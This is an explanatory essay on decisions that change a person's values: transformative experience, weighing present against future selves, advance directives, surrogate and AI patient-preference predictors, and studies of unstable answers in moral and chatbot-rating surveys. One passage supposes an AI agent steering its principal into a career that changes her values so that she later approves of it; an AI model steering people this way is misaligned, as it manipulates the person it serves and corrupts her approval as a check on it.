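Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be her, for instance by replacing her core preferences. A *transformative experience* is both. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she compares becoming a parent to becoming a vampire. A person cannot try out being a vampire before deciding, and becoming one might give her a taste for blood.

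Knowledge and preferences can also change separately. Tasting Vegemite teaches people what it tastes like but rarely alters their goals. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example in which preferences change without new knowledge. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love such a trip now but expects that he probably won't at ninety.

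More information could reduce a person's ignorance about parenthood without settling what she should do about a change in her preferences. Pettigrew has spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends and has watched some of them become parents and begin to value time with their children more. Even if he were certain that he would change in the same way, he would still have to decide whether to use his present preferences or his later ones.

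### Asking people who have done it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reject the fourth step of Paul's argument in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They agree that nobody can fully know what a new experience is like before having it, but they think people can often estimate how good or bad it will be. For example, few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but almost everyone can rationally avoid it.

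Dougherty and colleagues' main example is the Mystery Closet, a free fairground attraction that gives customers an experience they have never had before. All of its several thousand customers say it was very worthwhile, so Mary can reasonably go in even though she has no idea what happens inside. If half of all people liked a new food and half found it slightly nauseating, she could put her chance of liking it at 50 percent. They add that people can learn from watching others and from similar experiences of their own. A nursery teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about whether he would like being a parent.

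They also point out that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so if nobody can put a value on parenthood, nobody can calculate the value of accepting the date either.

Paul finds it strange to base this decision on statistics. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, deciding against one only because surveys show that parents are less satisfied on average. (Paul describes the real surveys as mixed, though on balance unfavourable to parenthood.) Dougherty and colleagues see nothing strange in Sally's decision, because she has revised a belief about what will satisfy her in response to new evidence. This seems right, since a person who relies on other people's reports can still be pursuing her own happiness.

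In practice, this is difficult because parents disagree much more than the closet's customers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Sarah Moss argues that a person may not know which group's figures apply to her. Suppose half of all women who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot simply assume that she has a 50 percent chance of finding birth miraculous. Pettigrew replies that the woman can still make a justified estimate from such data, even if it falls short of knowledge.

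Other people's reports can reduce ignorance a good deal, but the experience may already have changed the people who give them. A father who says he doesn't miss his old evenings out is judging by the preferences he has now. His report is good evidence that a new parent will come to feel the same way, but it doesn't show that giving up those evenings for parenthood is a good trade by the standards of someone who still loves them.

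### How much parents change

It is harder to say how much people's values change when they have children. German surveys that followed people over time show that values change until about age 40 in any case, so researchers have to separate the effect of having a child from that of getting older.

Long-running British surveys show that women's attitudes to gender roles become more traditional, on average, after a first child, while men's stay about the same. Among people who held progressive views beforehand, both mothers and fathers became more traditional. Some of that shift may be chance error, because people who give unusually progressive answers once tend to give more ordinary ones later.

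Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime* summarises a 2018 study by Lönnqvist and colleagues that followed Finnish couples from pregnancy until three months after the birth. The mothers' priorities shifted towards what psychologists call conservation values, such as security and tradition, and away from openness to change. Three months is too short to tell whether the shift lasts.

Parents may also have differed from other people before they had children. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* reports a study by Caroline Wehner and colleagues in which women who later had children already cared less about improving their status than other women did. A survey that only compared mothers with childless women would make this earlier difference look like an effect of motherhood.

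These results show that parents' values shift, but not that one set of core preferences replaces another. Averages could hide such replacements, because if one parent in ten changed completely and the rest stayed the same, the average would move only a little. Surveys about tradition and gender roles also don't measure the trade-offs that matter most here, such as how much of a career someone would give up for a child. On this evidence, a prospective parent should take seriously the possibility that her values will change, without assuming that they will change completely.

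### Weighing a present self against a later one

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. The present self relies on her own beliefs about what is likely to happen, since all the selves want those beliefs to be accurate. But the selves want different things, so she should take a weighted average of their utilities.

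Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values independence slightly less than conformity, but still enough that police work would frustrate her. She also expects that joining the police would make her value conformity more, and that she would then enjoy the job. The table uses his numbers.

| | Aneri's score now | Her later score if she takes the job |
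|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |

Let w be the weight of her later self, so that her present self has the remaining 1 − w. (Pettigrew also includes a past self, who agrees with the present one and doesn't affect the result.) The two jobs are then worth:

- Police officer: (1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w
- Conservation officer: (1 − w) × 6 + w × 6 = 6

The police job is worth more than conservation when 2 + 16w is greater than 6, so w, the weight on her later self, must be greater than 1/4. With a weight of 0.1, the police job is worth 3.6, and she should choose conservation. With a weight of 0.5, it is worth 10, and she should join the police.

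The later self will live with the result, but her preferences can't always settle the choice. Pettigrew gives the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, that danger will be gone. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. Her later approval therefore supports both choices equally, and only her present preference for a healthy child gives her a reason to wait.

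Giving all of a person's selves equal weight causes a different problem. Someone living under an oppressive government could work for modest reforms or learn to like things as they are. If she could learn to like them well enough, then under equal weights she should do that instead of seeking reform. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous in some cases and thinks it resembles selling out in milder ones.

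He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closer to the present one, either because they share more of its memories and beliefs or because they have similar values. Fernando, for example, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. If the retired Fernando's weight were fixed, his preference could always outweigh the present Fernando's by being strong enough, but it may not if his weight falls as his values move away from the present Fernando's.

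Under this rule, the more a child would change someone, the less the views they would hold as a parent count, which is awkward because they may live with the decision for fifty years. Pettigrew says a person may reasonably consider closeness, and he finds few requirements of any kind on the weights. Two people with Aneri's scores could therefore choose different jobs without either being irrational.

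The scores of different selves are also hard to compare. Suppose police work makes Aneri more enthusiastic about everything, so that her later score of 18 is equivalent to a 9 today. The police job is then worth 2 + 7w, and the weight at which the decision flips rises from 1/4 to 4/7. Pettigrew discusses ways to put different selves on one scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a reason to expect this to be difficult. It also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Pettigrew concedes that his method may give different answers depending on how finely the same outcomes are divided, and he recommends a description that includes everything any of the selves will ever care about.

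### Choosing without adding up scores

Paul's own solution is for a person to ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, which she can answer without knowing what she would find. But people could also discover what a year of solitary confinement is like, and hardly anyone should choose it for that reason. To judge which discoveries are worth making, a person needs some estimate of how good or bad they would be, and for that she again needs other people's reports. Curiosity also does little to help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and entering a monastery, and it seems a poor reason to create a child who will need years of care.

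The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) argues that people often work towards new values gradually, which she calls *aspiration*. Someone who takes a wine course may not yet enjoy good wine much, but she has a vague idea that there is something in it to appreciate, and she acts on that idea until she can appreciate it. According to Callard, prospective parents do something similar when they spend years thinking and learning about having children, so the decision is one step in a longer process. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, also hold that many transformative experiences happen gradually.

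Aspiration explains how a person can have a reason to change before she holds the values that would fully justify the change. It fits another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He can expect to if he spends time with a more light-hearted friend. It doesn't fit Aneri, who expects to become more conformist without aspiring to it. The wine student can drop the course at any point, but a parent can't return to being childless if she never acquires the values she hoped for.

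Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) held that the largest decisions are beyond rational calculation, because they may turn the person deciding into, in effect, someone else. She recommended acting reasonably instead, by making such changes less abrupt and easier to reverse. For instance, a couple can live together before they marry. This is good advice when a trial run is possible, but small steps can still add up to a large change. Someone may approve of each step by the values she holds at the time and end up with a life she would have refused at the start.

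### One principal with several rankings

Suppose Aneri has an AI agent that will act on her wishes for decades. At 25, her preferences are fully consistent, no matter how the agent asks about them. At 45, after a career in the police, her preferences are just as consistent, but she ranks her options differently. The agent then has a good utility function for each age but none that covers her whole life. Asking her again at either age won't help, because neither set of answers contains a mistake.

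The agent could ask Aneri how much weight to give her later self, but her answer would also depend on when it asked. At 25 she might say a tenth, which would send her into conservation, while at 45, as a contented police officer, she might say a half, which would have sent her into the police. A single-principal target therefore needs a rule for weighing the principal's selves against each other, and asking her at any one moment gives only the rule she favors then. Shared values may not settle this either, since a society can value both kinds of work without favoring one for Aneri.

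Judging the agent by Aneri's eventual approval would be risky. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as enrolling people in a pension scheme unless they opt out. A common way to judge a nudge is by whether the people nudged approve of it by their own standards. When the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve only because of that change. Similarly, an agent that steered Aneri into the police could earn her sincere thanks at 45 only because the work had changed her values.

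Few of an agent's tasks raise this problem, because booking a flight or buying groceries doesn't change what a person cares about. For decisions that might, the agent could follow Ullmann-Margalit's advice and look for steps that Aneri can reverse, such as riding along with a patrol for a month before she signs a contract. She can't try parenthood in the same way, and if the agent keeps postponing the decision until she is sure, she may become too old to have a child.

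## Patients whose earlier instructions conflict with their later wishes

Aneri could still tell her agent at 45 that she had changed, but a patient in a coma can't, and a patient with severe dementia may make requests that her doctors don't regard as decisions. To prepare for this, someone who is still *competent*, meaning able to understand and make medical decisions, can write an *advance directive*, a set of instructions for her care in case she loses that ability. If she hasn't written one, somebody else has to decide for her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. This person, usually a relative, is her *surrogate*.

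Advance directives are probably the closest existing practice to guiding an AI system by one person's preferences. Doctors act on a patient's recorded wishes, sometimes years later, when she can no longer correct a mistake.

### How often patients change their minds

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients the same questions about end-of-life care more than once in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014). They could calculate a stability rate for 24 studies, and in 17 of these, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. They gave no overall rate because the studies varied so much in the time between interviews and the definition of "stable", so the 70 percent figure doesn't apply to any particular length of time. Preferences changed less among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. They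 also changed less among people with more education than among those with less, and less among people who had already planned their care than among those who hadn't. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one, which is reassuring because many people write directives to refuse treatment.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and came to the opposite conclusion. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Researchers asked patients between two and seven times, and in the 15 best studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

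This measure makes people look less stable than they are, because it counts anyone who ever gave a different answer. Suppose every patient has a fixed preference but misreports it 10 percent of the time. If researchers ask twice, 18 percent of patients will seem to have changed their minds (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²). If they ask seven times, 52 percent will. That is also a rise of about 7 points per additional round, so random misreporting alone could produce the pattern. It would also explain why Murali and colleagues found no clear link between instability and study length, although 15 studies are too few to rule out a link.

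But some changes followed events or moods, which we would not expect from chance error. In one study, recently hospitalised patients were more likely to switch to preferring to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to switch from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment, and a doctor who simply followed their latest answer would be acting on that misunderstanding.

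*The stability of treatment preferences among patients* reports on 104 people with advanced cancer. At the start, 55 preferred care to prolong their lives and 49 preferred care to keep them comfortable. A month later, 81 percent gave the same answer. Over follow-ups of up to three months, 68 percent never changed their preference.

These patients are a useful test of the claim that shared values are a steadier guide for an AI system. A hospital that gave everyone the majority's choice would have gone against the wishes of 47 percent of the patients on the first day, compared with 19 percent if it had acted on each patient's own answer from a month earlier. The majority's choice could have stayed the same for years and still been wrong for nearly half of the patients.

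People sometimes answer broader questions more consistently. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times in 24 weeks how much various aims mattered to them. At least 80 percent were consistent about comfort, independence and three other aims, but only 61 percent were consistent about living longer. The lower figure matters because many of the hardest decisions for incapacitated patients are about whether to prolong their lives. Murali and colleagues, however, found that patients' overall goals changed about as often as their preferences for particular treatments.

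### How well relatives guess

A surrogate is usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly, so they test surrogates with imaginary cases, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes. They might ask a competent person to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and to say whether she would want treatment. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

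*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand. *I Wish I Knew* reviews later research on couples, which also found that planning ahead did little to improve partners' knowledge of each other's wishes.

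Relatives seem to rely partly on their own preferences when they predict what a patient would want. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) describes a study of end-of-life decisions in which 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves did.

The cancer patients matched their own month-old answers 81 percent of the time, while the surrogates matched their patients' answers 68 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the people and questions differed and many directives are far older than a month. Still, it suggests that a recent record of someone's wishes is a better guide than the guesses of the people who know her best, even though she may have changed her mind since.

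### The contented patient

The best-known dispute about directives concerns Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, found her severely incapacitated but also "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once written a directive saying that if she developed dementia, she should receive only palliative care, meaning care that only relieves suffering. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors would have to either override her instructions or let a cheerful woman die.

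Dworkin thinks they should follow the directive. He had already argued in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that one can consider such a patient either as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that she remains the same person throughout. Margo was competent when she made this decision about her own life, and she has not been competent to cancel it since. Dworkin also thinks that following the directive is good for her. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, which Margo still enjoys, but they also have what he calls *critical interests* in living a life they think is worthwhile as a whole. He believes that Margo can no longer form new critical interests, so her earlier ones still apply.

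This fits how people treat other wishes. A family that promises a dying man a grave in his home village seems to wrong him if it buries him in a cheaper cemetery instead, although he will never know and the burial can't make any part of his life less pleasant.

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. Margo would lose the rest of her life for the sake of ideals that may now mean nothing to her, whereas the man in the cemetery loses nothing he could still enjoy. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and rejects Dworkin's appeal to autonomy, arguing that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only desires she still has. Unlike a sleeping patient, who still has her wishes, Margo may have lost hers for good. Jaworska,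 in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If Jaworska is right about a particular patient, that patient's current concerns are values of her own and deserve more weight than a passing mood.

People also may not fully understand what they sign. Slides on dementia directives published by the National Academies list negative stereotypes, the tendency to overestimate how bad illness will feel, and the lack of any later chance to revise. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her directive rested on a false forecast, much like an assistant professor's dread of being denied tenure. In Dworkin's version, however, she refused because such a life would lack things she thought essential, such as self-awareness, and her cheerfulness doesn't show that she was wrong about that.

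As with Aneri at 25 and 45, more evidence about stability wouldn't settle the case. Margo could have helped by stating whether the directive should apply even if she seemed happy. That would have removed any doubt about what she meant, but Dresser could still object that Margo was deciding for someone whose life she didn't yet understand. A doctor who wants to avoid irreversible mistakes has some reason to give the antibiotics, but by Margo's earlier standards, years of unwanted life are also an irreversible harm.

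### Reversals that people can see coming

Some changes of mind are predictable, which gives a person the chance to prepare for them. A common example is impatience. The psychologist James Mazur (1987) proposed a formula for how the value of a reward falls with delay:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to her when she chooses. For example, suppose her k is 0.2 per day and she is choosing between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes ten days later.

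| When the smaller reward is due | Value of 50 | Value of 100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 33.3 | 50 |
| In 30 days | 50 / (1 + 0.2 × 30) = 7.1 | 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 40) = 11.1 | 100 |

A month ahead, she wants to wait for the 100. Her preference flips when the 50 is five days away, since both rewards are then worth 25 to her. The reversal comes from the shape of the curve, which is steep for short delays and flat for long ones, not from any change in the rewards or in what she knows. If each day of delay cut a reward's value by the same percentage, both values would shrink in proportion as the wait grew, and her preference would never reverse.

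A person who knows this about herself can act while she still prefers the 100, for example by locking the money away. Ulysses did something similar when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens.

In psychiatry, a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to treat a patient during a future episode of illness even if she then refuses. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) explains why this can be rational for people who have episodes of mania. They know that the next episode will almost certainly do them enormous damage, and may prefer that people they trust enforce treatment, even though it may be traumatic. Mania is much more than impatience, so the formula doesn't describe it, but like impatience it brings a temporary change of mind that the patient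 can foresee. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on the mailing list of a British charity. Of 932 who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea and 90 (10 percent) did not. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of the 932. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 26 held that their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half raised practical problems.

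Support may be lower among patients in general. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and some of them were carers. The question also began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which could have encouraged people to agree. But many supporters knew what coercion was like. Thirty-six percent of those who gave reasons had been involuntarily detained, compared with 25 percent of the opponents.

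Self-binding directives have a better claim to respect than Margo's because episodes of mania end. The patient can then review what her doctors did and renew or revoke her directive, which Margo will never be able to do.

Deciding when the directive should take effect is harder. Patients want treatment before the damage is done, but they may still be competent then, in which case doctors would be overruling a valid refusal. Some critics reject the whole approach. Gergel and colleagues note that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

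An AI agent would face the same conflict in less dramatic cases. Suppose Dana, who has lost money gambling, tells her agent to refuse any large withdrawal she requests late at night. Late one night, she asks for $5,000 and says her sister needs it for a hospital deposit. If the agent always refuses, it will sometimes fail her in a real emergency. But if it releases the money whenever she gives a plausible reason, the rule won't stop her from gambling.

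### An AI model of the patient

Most people never write a directive, and relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, so some ethicists want to predict patients' wishes by computer. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to learn what people of a patient's age, sex and background tend to want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of groups and ignores her own reasons.

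*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records or answers to questions about treatment. It describes a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model built on surveys might predict that most women like her would refuse it, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues also want the model to estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

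Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed or formally tested a prototype. Starke, Schopp and colleagues built something simpler in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using survey data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on data likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the answers were split. If 65 percent of participants wanted resuscitation, for example, a model could score 65 percent by always predicting yes.

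Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients created from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. After reading 28 of a patient's choices between treatments, the model predicted 20 others with about 70 percent accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample choices to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off.

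Earp and colleagues expect better results from long interviews. They cite a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a language-model simulation of each person. They suggest that 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the project's 85 percent is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 81 percent of their answers, as the cancer patients did after a month, such a model would match about 69 percent of them (0.85 × 0.81), roughly what relatives achieve. Newer models may do better, but no predictor can be expected to match a person's answers much more reliably than she repeats them herself.

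Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reported that no hospital had yet deployed such a system, according to experts in the field. At the time, however, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, was taking first steps towards a pilot at a Seattle hospital.

The proposal handles some changes of mind better than a directive does. A patient could ask the designers to leave out old posts that no longer reflect her views, and they could add material from the weeks before she fell ill, whereas a written directive might be ten years old by then. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each period of her life. A model trained equally on twenty years of her emails might average the views she held over that time.

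If a patient's values change after she loses competence, Earp and colleagues choose to have the model predict the values she held when she was last autonomous. In Margo's case, a better predictor would therefore make Dworkin's answer more precise but wouldn't meet Dresser's objection. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a related problem, that a model may be able to predict what a patient thinks about a future illness but not what the future person will want. Earp and colleagues say that carers should ask about an incapacitated patient's current attitudes, which may deserve consideration in their own right, but they don't explain how much these should count against a confident prediction of her earlier ones.

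They also don't want the model to copy every choice she would have made. If a morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse a drip, they think doctors should follow her deeper values and give her one. This would protect patients from choices they might regret. But her record may not show which refusals came from fear and which from conviction, so the designers would need a rule for telling them apart.

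It would be safer to show her the prediction while she can still disagree with it. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the model could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. She might approve whatever sounded plausible, since Wu's chatbot raters often defended answers they had rejected. She could reduce this risk by answering the most important questions herself before she reads the draft.

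## Kidney patients and chatbot answers judged twice by the same people

The cancer patients who changed their answers within a month may have had good reasons, such as a new scan or a bad week of treatment. Such reasons are less likely to arise over a shorter period. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public the same moral questions up to ten times in less than two weeks. The questions were about strangers, so events in the participants' own lives gave them little reason to change their answers.

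### One kidney, two patients

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient. Some were related to age, such as the years of life a transplant would add. Others included time on the waiting list, dependent children, drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Sessions were about two days apart, and 404 people completed at least three.

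Some of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the other seven facts all favoured the second. Other pairs were harder. In one of these, the first patient was obese but had no criminal record and didn't drink. The second had a normal weight and three children, but had two convictions for violent crime and had a drink every day. The remaining facts were the same for both.

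Keswani and colleagues define *response stability* as the share of times a person gave her more common answer to a pair. If she chose the first patient 8 times out of 10, her stability for that pair is 80 percent and her *response instability* is 20 percent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent across the six pairs and was lowest for the two easy ones.

Between 80 and 94 percent of the answers matched the person's usual one, even though most participants had presumably never thought about how to allocate kidneys. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to act on one person's wishes.

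However, someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would usually get more of one side than the other, so her average stability would be about 0.62, an instability of 38 percent. The hardest pairs reached more than half of that. If errors are independent, someone who gives her usual answer 80 percent of the time will contradict herself on 32 percent of repeated questions, compared with 19 percent for the cancer patients after a month.

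People who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed, in which case the true instability would be higher. But the participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

### Learning, tiredness or chance

People changed their answers more often on pairs that were difficult by their own standards, and people who considered more facts gave less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The first finding is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a random utility model predicts it too. When two patients seem almost equally deserving, a small error can reverse the choice.

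They also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then checked how often a person's models from two sessions gave the same answer for 10,000 new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). This is better evidence of real change, since chance errors should be as common after two days as after eight.

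The researchers divided people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median, and found three patterns:

- The 196 people with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them.
- Another 55 changed their answers, but their models stayed fairly stable. They kept weighing many facts in much the same way.
- The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weights they gave to the facts shifted considerably between sessions.

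People in the first group may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight facts and started taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better. Their choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons as well.

Reasons may not settle the matter, though, because a person can choose consistently without knowing which facts guide her choices. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings that fitted their choices worst, apparently because they said many facts had influenced them but used only a few.

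Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's choices together. The individual networks also tended to get worse over time for the least stable group.

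But GPT-2, which modeled everybody's choices, made more errors than the networks based on each person's own record. This was true in every group, even the least stable one. Part of the difference may come from using another kind of model. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that shared values are a better target because individuals are unstable.

### Similar prompts, different scores

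Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same kind of instability in two collections of human feedback on chatbots. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers by how good they were. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be to fulfil them. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

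They found similar prompts using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This saved them from reading every pair, but it makes both percentages hard to interpret.

For PRISM, the method compared the prompts, not the chatbot's answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same answer twice. In the other 71, the rater saw two different answers and may have liked one better.

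The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms came from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three of the prompt pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. In about 106 of the rating pairs for those four, the rater scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher. The researcher expected this, yet these rating pairs seem to be among the 240 inconsistent ones.

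The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On these, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. Two of the prompts asked how to override the safety controls of a nuclear reactor, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. The wording also shifted the group's average, from 80 to 65, as it did in the disease problem. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is in other feedback.

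Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs, almost three times the overall figure of 19.9 percent. The median counts each rater once, while the overall figure gives more weight to raters with more pairs, so a few very consistent raters with many pairs could have lowered the overall figure.

That doesn't seem to be the explanation here. An earlier draft reported that only 27 percent of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pairs. If most raters had none, the median would be zero. The 56.4 percent median appears to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs described in an appendix, 54.9 percent of which were inconsistent. Many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt. The median therefore doesn't show that a typical rater contradicts herself more than half the time.

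### Four types of answer

In the most reliable part of the PRISM analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four types, two of which psychologists had already described: non-attitudes and constructed preferences.

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
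|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact, caused by a confusing task or a careless rater | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Improve the task or screen the raters |
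| Genuine preference, though not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The rater may have found the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one time and evasive the other. The change in score for a polite greeting, from 10 to 100, is harder to explain.

These labels are interpretations. For each case, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, so they labeled all 18 such cases non-attitudes. A different reader might attribute some of them to carelessness or to annoyance with the rest of the conversation. The 44 cases also don't show how often people give the same answer the same score, because all of them were inconsistent to begin with.

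Most of the non-attitudes also matter little for an alignment target. For example, it isn't important if a user has no view on how an AI system says hello. The constructed preferences are more worrying because they tend to concern matters of taste or value on which the system needs guidance.

Asking raters the same question twice cannot reveal every fault. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may score consistently even though they are judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the task, or comparing how different groups use the same scale.

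### Unsteady answers from people who know what they want

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the political scientists Jenke and King (2026) doubt that changed answers show a lack of preferences. In 53 surveys, they asked people to choose between two options, such as two candidates, and repeated the question a few minutes later. On average, 23 percent of people changed their answer. Rewriting the questions more clearly barely reduced that share.

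They then tried telling people which option was better. In one survey, participants learned only that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country. The participants then voted for four separate offices. Anyone who wanted the best outcome should have chosen Candidate A every time, but 45 percent split their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of 50.5 percent did so.

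Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is built into human decisions, and that people can give varying answers even when they know what they prefer. One possible explanation is *probability matching*, in which someone who thinks A has a 75 percent chance of being better chooses A about 75 percent of the time instead of always. The votes were hypothetical, and some participants may have had other motives, such as not wanting to give one side every office. Still, the experiments show that unstable answers are poor evidence that a person has no preference.

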